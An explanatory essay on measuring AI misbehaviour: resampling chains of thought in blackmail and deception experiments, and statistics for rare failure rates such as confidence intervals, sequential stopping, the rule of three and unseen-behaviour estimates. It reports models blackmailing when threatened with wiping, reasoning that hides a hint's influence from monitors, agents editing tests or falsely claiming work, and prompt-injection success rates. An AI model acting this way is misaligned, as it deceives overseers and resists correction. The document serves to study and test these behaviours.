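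The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the result for plans. The stricter measure filters out any continuation in which the removed idea reappears. A run that never again contains anything like "threaten to expose the affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail, almost by definition, so the filter itself produces part of the large effect of plans. The same filter discarded every continuation that mentioned survival again, and the outcomes barely changed.

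The threat of being wiped may still have influenced the models. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and a model could act on them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because their method examines only the text. They also started from runs that ended in blackmail on one prompt, so their results don't measure how often these models blackmail anyone.

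### Inserted sentences

Earlier studies often tested written reasoning by inserting a sentence the researchers wrote and checking whether the outcome changed. Macar and colleagues suspected that such edits understate the reasoning's influence, because the model would never have written those sentences there. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they compared sentences the model produced when resampled at the insertion point with sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from a different run of the same model. All the sentences were meant to discourage the harmful act, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern.

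The foreign sentences mostly had almost no effect on the outcome rates. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour.

The immediate effects on the text differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67% of resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of foreign ones. It ignored 11% of resampled sentences and about a quarter of foreign ones. On maths problems, however, it ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones (32% compared with 9%). The advantage of resampled sentences may therefore not extend beyond decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario.

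Content may also explain some of the gap. A sentence the model writes for a particular spot tends to respond to the text before it, like "However, that's speculative" after a far-fetched idea about a passcode. The handwritten sentences were more generic, like "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The comparison therefore varies both the content of the sentence and its source.

The models may not be able to tell when text isn't their own, either. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) gave models partial reasoning, edited in half of the cases, and asked them to detect the edits. Their accuracy was typically not significantly better than chance.

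### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

A model's answer sometimes depends on information that its reasoning leaves out. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose one run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

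The rate of the hinted answer rose as Macar and colleagues copied more of each chosen run. Some rise was inevitable, because every chosen run ended at that answer and its last sentences nearly state it. But the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, also appeared 30% less often in the hinted runs. Macar and colleagues call this pattern nudged reasoning and warn that a monitor looking for one identifiable lie may not find any.

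Macar and colleagues sampled differently in their last case study, in which a small Qwen model read résumés for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The candidates' names suggested different ethnicities and genders. For each résumé and name, the researchers generated 500 runs, took one continuation from each sentence, and pooled similar sentences across runs. The pooled results describe what a type of sentence does on average, which is a claim about the policy, whereas a hundred continuations from one sentence describe only that point in one run.

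The effects were modest. On one résumé, a sentence reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. On another, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to help the candidate, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

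### When the outcome is settled

Two studies from 2026 resampled runs to find the point at which the outcome becomes hard to change, with quite different results. Merrill and Srivastava sampled 50 continuations per prefix and looked for single sentences that raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive runs contained such a sentence. On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

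Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether models refuse or comply with harmful and benign requests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They found that the outcome was mostly settled after the first 20% of the reasoning. The text often seemed to waver later, but about 74% of these apparent changes of stance came when at least 95% of continuations already ended the same way.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Merrill and Srivastava kept only starting states that had produced both honest and deceptive runs, so the outcome was still open when each run began. Ri and colleagues used a broad set of test prompts, and when a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the outcome is almost certain before it starts reasoning.

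### Cost, and what remains unknown about cause

Resampling takes many tokens. The 2024 forking-paths analysis needed about a million tokens per answer, or $2 with GPT-3.5. The runs in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of one such run would take about 30 million tokens, if each continuation covered half the run on average. Merrill and Srivastava generated 91.5 billion tokens, even with a search that tested only about 14 or 15 prefixes per run.

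Statistical smoothing can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues pooled results from neighbouring positions between forks. With estimates at every fourth token, 30 smoothed samples were about as good as 100 raw ones. However, smoothing gave no advantage around large forks and was slightly worse than the raw data around the largest ones. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring.

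Even with unlimited samples, resampling measures only a sentence's total effect, including everything the model later writes because of it. Bogdan and colleagues looked for direct links between sentences with a separate technique, which blocks the model's attention to a sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling as less local than methods that trace each step to earlier ones. The measured effect also depends on what the model would have written instead. If the model would write much the same sentence in every run, there is almost nothing to compare it with.

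A limit on the length of continuations can create false turning points. If the model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and the evaluator allows 1,024 after each prefix, the success rate will jump once the remaining work fits within the limit, whether or not the latest step was a breakthrough. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) controlled for this by comparing each prefix with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. The study tested two small models on 89 maths problems each. Only 1 of the 178 model-problem pairs had a prefix with a large advantage that a moderately longer fresh start couldn't match. The prefixes still saved work, and continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly.

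Resampling also can't show what happens inside the network. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a run would end in refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. They take this as evidence that the outcome is largely present before any visible reasoning.

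But they used one run per prompt, so the classifier could succeed just by recognizing which prompts the model tends to refuse. It would then estimate the per-prompt rate well without predicting how a particular run will end. Bulut found this problem with a similar classifier that predicted success on maths problems. It scored 0.849 across problems at the fourth token. When he compared only runs on the same problem, using 256 runs for each of 22 problems, it scored 0.496.

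## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs on one prompt

To claim that a policy leaks a password in 4% of runs on one prompt, an evaluator has to repeat that prompt, and the number of repeats limits how precise the claim can be. The evaluator runs the prompt n times, counts k leaks, and estimates the per-prompt rate p as p̂ = k/n. If the runs are independent, this is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. The count follows the binomial distribution:

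P(k leaks) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs leak. If the true rate is 4%, 100 runs produce exactly four leaks only about 20% of the time, at most one leak 9% of the time, and seven or more 11% of the time.

### The standard error

The judge's verdict on a run is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. A verdict of 1 is 1 − p away from that average and a verdict of 0 is p away. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the total of n verdicts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

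SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 4% and n = 100 this is 2.0 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

The textbook 95% interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p̂ because p is unknown. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Three leaks in 100 runs give a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%.

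With 100 runs, the lower limit falls below zero when 1, 2 or 3 of them leak, even though a leak rate cannot be negative. When none leak, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The bigger problem is coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At n = 100, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage can be worse for low rates. At a true rate of 4%, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 90.6%. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 8.7% of experiments and above it in only 0.7%, so its errors mostly make the model look safer than it is.

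Increasing the number of runs, n, doesn't always improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate p of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 runs and 79.2% with 592. When exactly one run fails, which happens about 15% of the time, the interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 runs and just misses it with 592. Coverage is this unstable despite the hundreds of runs because the expected number of failures is only about three. Textbooks often require np(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues note that 40 runs at a true rate of 50% meet even the stricter requirement and still give only 91.9% coverage. An evaluator also can't check the requirement without knowing p.

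### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes the main flaw by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within z standard errors of p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving that condition for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 leaks in 100 runs, the interval is centred on 4.7% and runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 8.5%, the standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 1.7, so an observed rate of 3% would be barely compatible with it.

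The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For three leaks in 100 runs, its upper limit is 8.5%, the rate at which three or fewer leaks would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is 0.6%, the rate at which three or more would have a probability of 2.5%. Evaluators who only want an upper bound can put the whole 5% on one side, which lowers the upper limit to 7.6%. Scholten and colleagues used this one-sided version for the leak bounds in their unlearning tests.

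The third method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each rate. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, the resulting distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 3 in 100 this is Beta(4, 98), with a mean of 4/102, or 3.9%. Its middle 95%, called a credible interval, runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. The same can't be said of a confidence interval, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the experiment were repeated many times.

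| Method | Interval for 3 leaks in 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 4% and n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.3% to 6.3% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 93.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 96.4% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1.1% to 8.4% | 93.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Brown and colleagues prefer Wilson or a beta posterior with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), when n is 40 or less. For 3 in 100, the Jeffreys interval is 0.9% to 7.8%. Both groups favour intervals whose coverage is close to 95% on average. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so it's better for certifying that a rate is below a limit, while Wilson is fine for error bars on a plot.

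The uniform prior has little influence here because it adds only the equivalent of one leak and one clean run to the 100 real runs. It would matter much more with ten runs. It also gives leak rates above 50% the same total probability as rates below 50%, though few people would consider them equally likely for a model trained to keep secrets.

Another popular method, the bootstrap, works badly for rare events. It draws many new samples of size n, with replacement, from the recorded verdicts and reports the spread of their averages. For 3 leaks in 100 runs, it gives an interval of 0% to 7%, even though the rate can't be zero if leaks have occurred. Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was too low in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using it for tests with fewer than 100 items.

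### How many runs to plan for

The standard error also determines how many runs a given precision requires. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin m and solving for n gives the first formula in the table.

| Aim | Formula | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points at p = 50% | n = (1.96/m)² × p(1 − p) | 385 |
| ±1 point at p = 50% | same | 9,604 |
| ±1 point at p = 4% | same | 1,476 |
| Standard error of 10% of the rate, at p = 1% | n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²) | 9,900 |
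| Tell 5% from 10%, with 80% power | n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)² | about 430 per side |

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so 385 runs are enough for a margin of about 5 points whatever the rate is. But that margin is too wide for a rate near 1%, so for rare behaviours the target should be relative to the rate. In the fourth row, the 9,900 runs should contain about 99 leaks. The standard error is 0.1 points, so the 95% interval will run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. In general, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences of a rare behaviour, so a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs.

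The last row compares two policies, such as a model before and after a fix. The variances of the two estimates add, so with n runs on each side the standard error of their difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). The evaluator declares a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Power is the chance of declaring a difference when there is one. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because the observed gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap 20% of the time.

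With 100 runs per side, the chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% is about 27%. A developer who halves the leak rate and tests it this way will usually find no significant improvement. Detecting a drop from 7.5% to 5% takes nearly 1,500 runs per side.

These formulas use the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning, but the final analysis should use one of the better intervals. For comparisons in small samples, Bowyer and colleagues suggest sampling from the two beta posteriors and counting how often one value exceeds the other. If one version leaks 3 times in 100 and another 10 times in 100, uniform priors give a 97.5% probability that the second has the higher leak rate.

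### Graded scores

Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. An evaluator can choose a threshold before the test, count the scores above it and use the binomial methods. Examining every threshold requires a bound on the whole distribution of scores.

Let F(x) be the probability that a run scores at most x, and Fₙ(x) the share of the n sampled runs that do. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the largest gap between the two curves:

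P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to α, the accepted chance of error, gives ε = √(ln(2/α)/2n). Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question, so ε is 0.042 at α = 5%. If 30% of the answers score above 0.5, then with 95% confidence the true share is between 25.8% and 34.2%, the same margin holds at every other threshold simultaneously, and the true average score is within 0.042 of the sample average. The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

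At a single threshold chosen in advance, the binomial margin would be 2.8 points instead of 4.2. The difference is much greater for rare high scores. If 3 of the 1,024 answers score above 0.9, the one-sided DKW bound on the true share is 4.1%, while the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.8%. Narrowing the DKW band to ±1 point takes 18,445 runs. DKW therefore works well for describing a whole distribution of scores, but not for showing that extreme scores are rare.

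### What counts as an independent run

These formulas all assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability of showing the behaviour. A few common features of testing software can make this assumption false.

- **Stored answers.** If a server saves its first answer and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, 100 calls contain one run. (Saving only the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, provided that it samples each answer afresh.) Reusing one random seed causes the same problem.
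- **Shared state.** Runs in one conversation aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next. An agent can also find files or database entries that a previous run left behind. Each run needs a fresh conversation and a reset environment.
- **Counting tokens.** A hundred answers of 500 tokens contain 50,000 tokens but only 100 verdicts. Using 50,000 as n would make the standard error about 22 times too small.

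Partial dependence between runs also makes the estimate less precise. If the runs come in groups of m and verdicts within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the binomial value. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers in 20 conversations of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance triples, so the 100 answers estimate the rate about as precisely as 33 independent ones.

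The rate also has to stay the same during the test. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, warns that if the model changes midway, decisions about when to stop can be invalid. Comparing the leak counts in the first and second halves of a test can reveal a large change.

The interval accounts only for what varies between the runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation alongside sampling. If all 100 runs use the same saved copy of a website, the interval applies to the leak rate with that copy, not with the live site.

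### Stopping when the result looks good

Except for the Bayesian one, the methods so far also assume that the evaluator fixes n beforehand. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 10%. By the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, any of these results is enough: no leaks in 29 runs, at most one in 46, at most two in 61, or at most three in 76. If the true rate is exactly 10%, a test of any one of these sizes wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time.

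Suppose the evaluator does 29 runs and, each time the model fails, extends the test, first to 46 runs, then to 61, then to 76. The model then has four chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly passing it to 10.3%, and more chances would raise that probability further. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that the intersection of successive fixed-n confidence intervals eventually becomes empty. An evaluator who keeps adding runs and recomputing the interval is therefore certain to eventually get one that excludes the true rate.

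The simplest remedy is to fix n in advance. An evaluator who expects to need early results can instead schedule a few checks of the results and use a stricter standard at each. With four checks, allowing each a 1.25% chance of error keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such group sequential designs as traditional in clinical trials but usually infeasible for online experiments. A schedule is much easier to keep when testing a model, because the evaluator controls when the runs happen.

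A confidence sequence lets the evaluator check the results any number of times. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each n, with a probability of at least 1 − α that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

An evaluator can test a candidate leak rate p by imagining a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against p. After k leaks in n runs, the gambler gives the next run a leak probability of q = (k + 1)/(n + 2). A leak multiplies the money by q/p, and a clean run multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so the gambler has no expected profit. Because the money starts at 1 unit and never goes negative, it then has at most a 1 in 20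 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator can therefore reject any p for which the gambler's money reaches 20 units.

For this betting rule the products simplify, and the 95% interval contains every p for which

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 0.05/(n + 1)

For 3 leaks in 100 runs, the interval is 0.15% to 13%, compared with 1.0% to 8.5% for the Wilson interval. It is wider because it must remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. After 3 leaks in 76 runs, 10% is still well inside the interval, so the evaluator in the example couldn't yet certify the model.

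Two recent papers apply the idea to benchmarks, where an evaluator can also choose which questions to ask. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to guide the choice, and *CELEUS* (2026) stops once its interval reaches a target precision.

A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped. With a uniform prior, 3 leaks in 100 runs give Beta(4, 98) whether the evaluator planned 100 runs or stopped there on a whim. Bayesians therefore object that none of this should be necessary, but the posterior doesn't protect against wrongly passing a model with a particular rate. An evaluator who uses the same prior and stops as soon as the posterior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 10% can pass the model after 28, 45, 60 or 75 runs. Each is one run earlier than in the example, so a model with a true rate of 10% would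 pass slightly more often. The 95% holds on average over rates drawn from the prior, so it gives little assurance if the prior was chosen for convenience.

Pilditch's tool, optstop, uses a Bayesian stopping rule. It stops sampling when a 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default regardless of whether the result is favourable. In nine test settings it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were averages over about 200 questions with at most ten runs each, so they don't show that a few runs are enough to estimate the rate on one prompt precisely.

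A rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough has its own bias at low rates, because the interval narrows quickly when no failures have appeared yet. optstop therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. Pilditch also stresses that the rule guarantees a narrow interval but not its stated coverage. In a simulation of the model optstop uses to pool yes-or-no results across questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

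## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the evaluator runs the password prompt 100 times and none of the answers leaks the password. The estimated leak rate is zero, but a policy that leaks in 1% of runs would also produce no leaks in 100 runs 37% of the time. A test with no leaks can limit how high the rate is likely to be, with the limit depending on the number of runs, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

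### The rule of three

At a true rate of p, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about complication rates of zero, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, while the exact one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 9.5%.

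| Rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Failures expected in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |

If all the runs use one prompt, the bound applies to the failure rate on that prompt. If each run uses a new prompt drawn at random from the prompt distribution, the bound applies to the average failure rate over that distribution, and the model may fail far more often on individual prompts.

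Good models often fail a test that requires zero failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the first row, has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance. An evaluator who expects a few failures should plan a larger test that allows for them, such as 473 runs with at most one failure.

Adding the bounds for separate categories also gives too high a bound on their total. Suppose a model has no failures in 299 runs for each of ten categories of harm, and the evaluator wants to bound the sum of the ten failure rates. Adding ten bounds of 1% gives 10%, but if the rates summed to 10%, ten tests with no failures would be almost impossible. The chance of that result is 5% when the rates sum to only 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because combining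 its bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5%.

### How much a clean result should change your mind

The upper bound shows which failure rates a test with no failures excludes, but not how well the test separates two rates below the bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate against the lower by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

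Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, as many as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The probability of seeing no failures is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.594, if the failure rate is 0.1%, and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 0.771, if it is 0.05%. An evaluator who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. The same result does exclude rates above 0.57% with 95% confidence.

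Kaur works for a security vendor, APIsec, which may have an interest in how people judge such tests, but the derivation is short and anyone can check it by hand. The ratio for a single failure in 520 prompts is just as easy to calculate:

| Rates compared | Ratio after a clean result | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
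| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither rate, and a ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. When failures are rare, a test with no failures provides almost no evidence, while a test with one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.13%, and that above this the test with no failures is stronger evidence.

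That conclusion is correct but easy to misread. In the first row, both results favour the lower rate, even the one with a failure, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%, as in the second row, for the failure to favour it and the clean result to outweigh that failure.

The ratios also depend on which rates the evaluator compares. Kaur always compares a rate with half that rate, reasoning that a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. After 520 prompts without a failure, the ratio for a 0.1% rate is 0.77 against half that rate and 0.59 against a model that never fails, which is still weak evidence.

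It takes 458 prompts without a failure to shift the odds by a factor of ten toward a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, and 4,602 to shift them as far toward 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through a suite that size without a failure 12% of the time, and through AdvBench 59% of the time.

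### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

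t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, a system would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. They argued that better statistics couldn't fix this, because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

Nearly the same formula holds for runs of a language model if the evaluator starts with a uniform prior. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the probability that the next million uses will also be without a failure is about 0.3%.

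The estimated chance that the next run fails depends on the prior, and priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After 299 runs without a failure, that chance is 0.33% under the uniform prior and 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, see such differences as a reason to build the available evidence into the prior instead of pretending to have none.

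Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The model's failure rate is either 0.1%, which the regulator calls unsafe, or 0.05%, which it calls safe. If the regulator starts with even odds between the two, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 runs without a failure. If earlier evidence has already lowered the odds of the higher rate to 1 to 10, the test only has to shift them by a factor of 10, which takes 4,602 runs.

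Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this reply and thought it helped only a little, because the prior evidence must itself be obtained. Suppose a team's last ten products all met their reliability target. With a uniform prior on the team's success rate, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, which is well short of near-certainty. That figure also assumes the eleventh product is similar to the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. An evaluator who wants to count a previous model's clean runs towards its successor has the same difficulty, since nobody knows how much of the old record still applies after retraining.

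The other way to save runs is to use a more discriminating test. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Lowering the odds of a 0.1% failure rate against a 0.05% rate by the same factor would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures.

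These numbers are invented for illustration, and the real values for a campaign are hard to find. Measuring the 90% requires models known to be unsafe, and the 10% matters just as much. If the campaign also broke 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would lower the odds that a model is unsafe by less than a factor of eight. A hundred prompts count as one trial if the attacker adapts to each reply. Such a campaign tests whether a determined attacker can break the model, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. Importance sampling can make rare outputs common in a test and still recover their original probability.

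In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini restated their earlier point that each claim, at each level of confidence, requires a certain amount of failure-free operation. They complained that readers had instead attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had by then made much longer tests practical, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the oracle, the part of the test that decides whether an output is correct (for a language model, the judge).

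### Behaviours nobody thought to count

All of these calculations need a definition of failure. If an evaluator counts only leaked passwords, the count won't show how often the agent emails a password's owner to complain. Although we can't estimate the rate of a behaviour nobody has imagined, we can estimate the total probability of all the kinds of behaviour that haven't appeared yet.

Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 runs of a coding agent and sorts them by what happened. In 940 runs the agent did the task properly, in 30 it gave up, in 14 it edited the tests instead of the code, and in 8 it claimed to have done work it hadn't. Each of the other 8 runs contains something that happened only once, such as deleting a log file. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run is of an unseen kind is

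(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n = 8/1,000 = 0.8%

This works because, if the runs are shuffled, the last one is of a kind absent from the other 999 exactly when its kind occurs once in the whole sample, and 8 of the 1,000 runs are of such a kind. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the chance that the thousandth run shows a kind not seen in the first 999. The chance for the 1,001st run is slightly different, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

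Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating the total probability of kinds missing from a sample at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and Good published the method in 1953. Geneticists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence. A simpler method takes each kind's share of the sample as its probability. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that the probabilities of the seen kinds then add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the unseen ones.

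The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of a single behaviour that the evaluator named in advance and never saw in the 1,000 runs. The unseen kinds together can exceed that bound because there may be many of them. They account for about 0.8% of outputs, so about 8 of the next 1,000 runs should belong to kinds missing from the first 1,000.

The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of roughly √8/1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, if we treat the eight singletons as a random count. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are much looser. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that allows the true unseen share in a sample of 1,000 to exceed its expected value by up to 5.5 points at the 5% level.

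A bigger problem is that the evaluator decides what counts as a kind. If every distinct text is its own kind, nearly all long answers occur only once, and the estimated probability that the next answer will be new is close to one, which is correct but useless. If the evaluator instead files the eight odd runs under "other misbehaviour", that kind has occurred eight times, no kind has occurred exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero, even though the agent hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore write the sorting rules before reading the runs, and make them fine enough to separate behaviours that call for different responses.

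New kinds of behaviour can be harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses a version of the estimate that counts only the "interesting" kinds seen once. If three of the eight odd runs were harmful, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind of harm is about 0.3%. If none were, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't prove that new harms are impossible, just as a clean test doesn't prove that the password is safe.

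### Zero results in developers' reports

The system cards in which AI developers report tests of their models contain many results of zero. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the model declined all 300 prompts that broke the company's rules on elections. If those prompts were a random sample of such requests, the rule of three would put the average failure rate below 1%. In 120 longer conversations on the same subject, ten in each of 12 scenarios, simulated users escalated their requests step by step. The model responded appropriately in 91% of them, so its perfect score on single requests was a poor guide to how it handled escalating ones.

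Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model found "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test.) The card's summary doesn't give the number of outputs monitored, but it must be more than 10,000, because the summary reports other misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of them. With 10,000 outputs, the bound would be 0.03%. The bound applies only to behaviour the monitor would have recognized, which is a serious limitation when the behaviour is oversight evasion.

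The choice of denominator matters most in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. For web browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios. Counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

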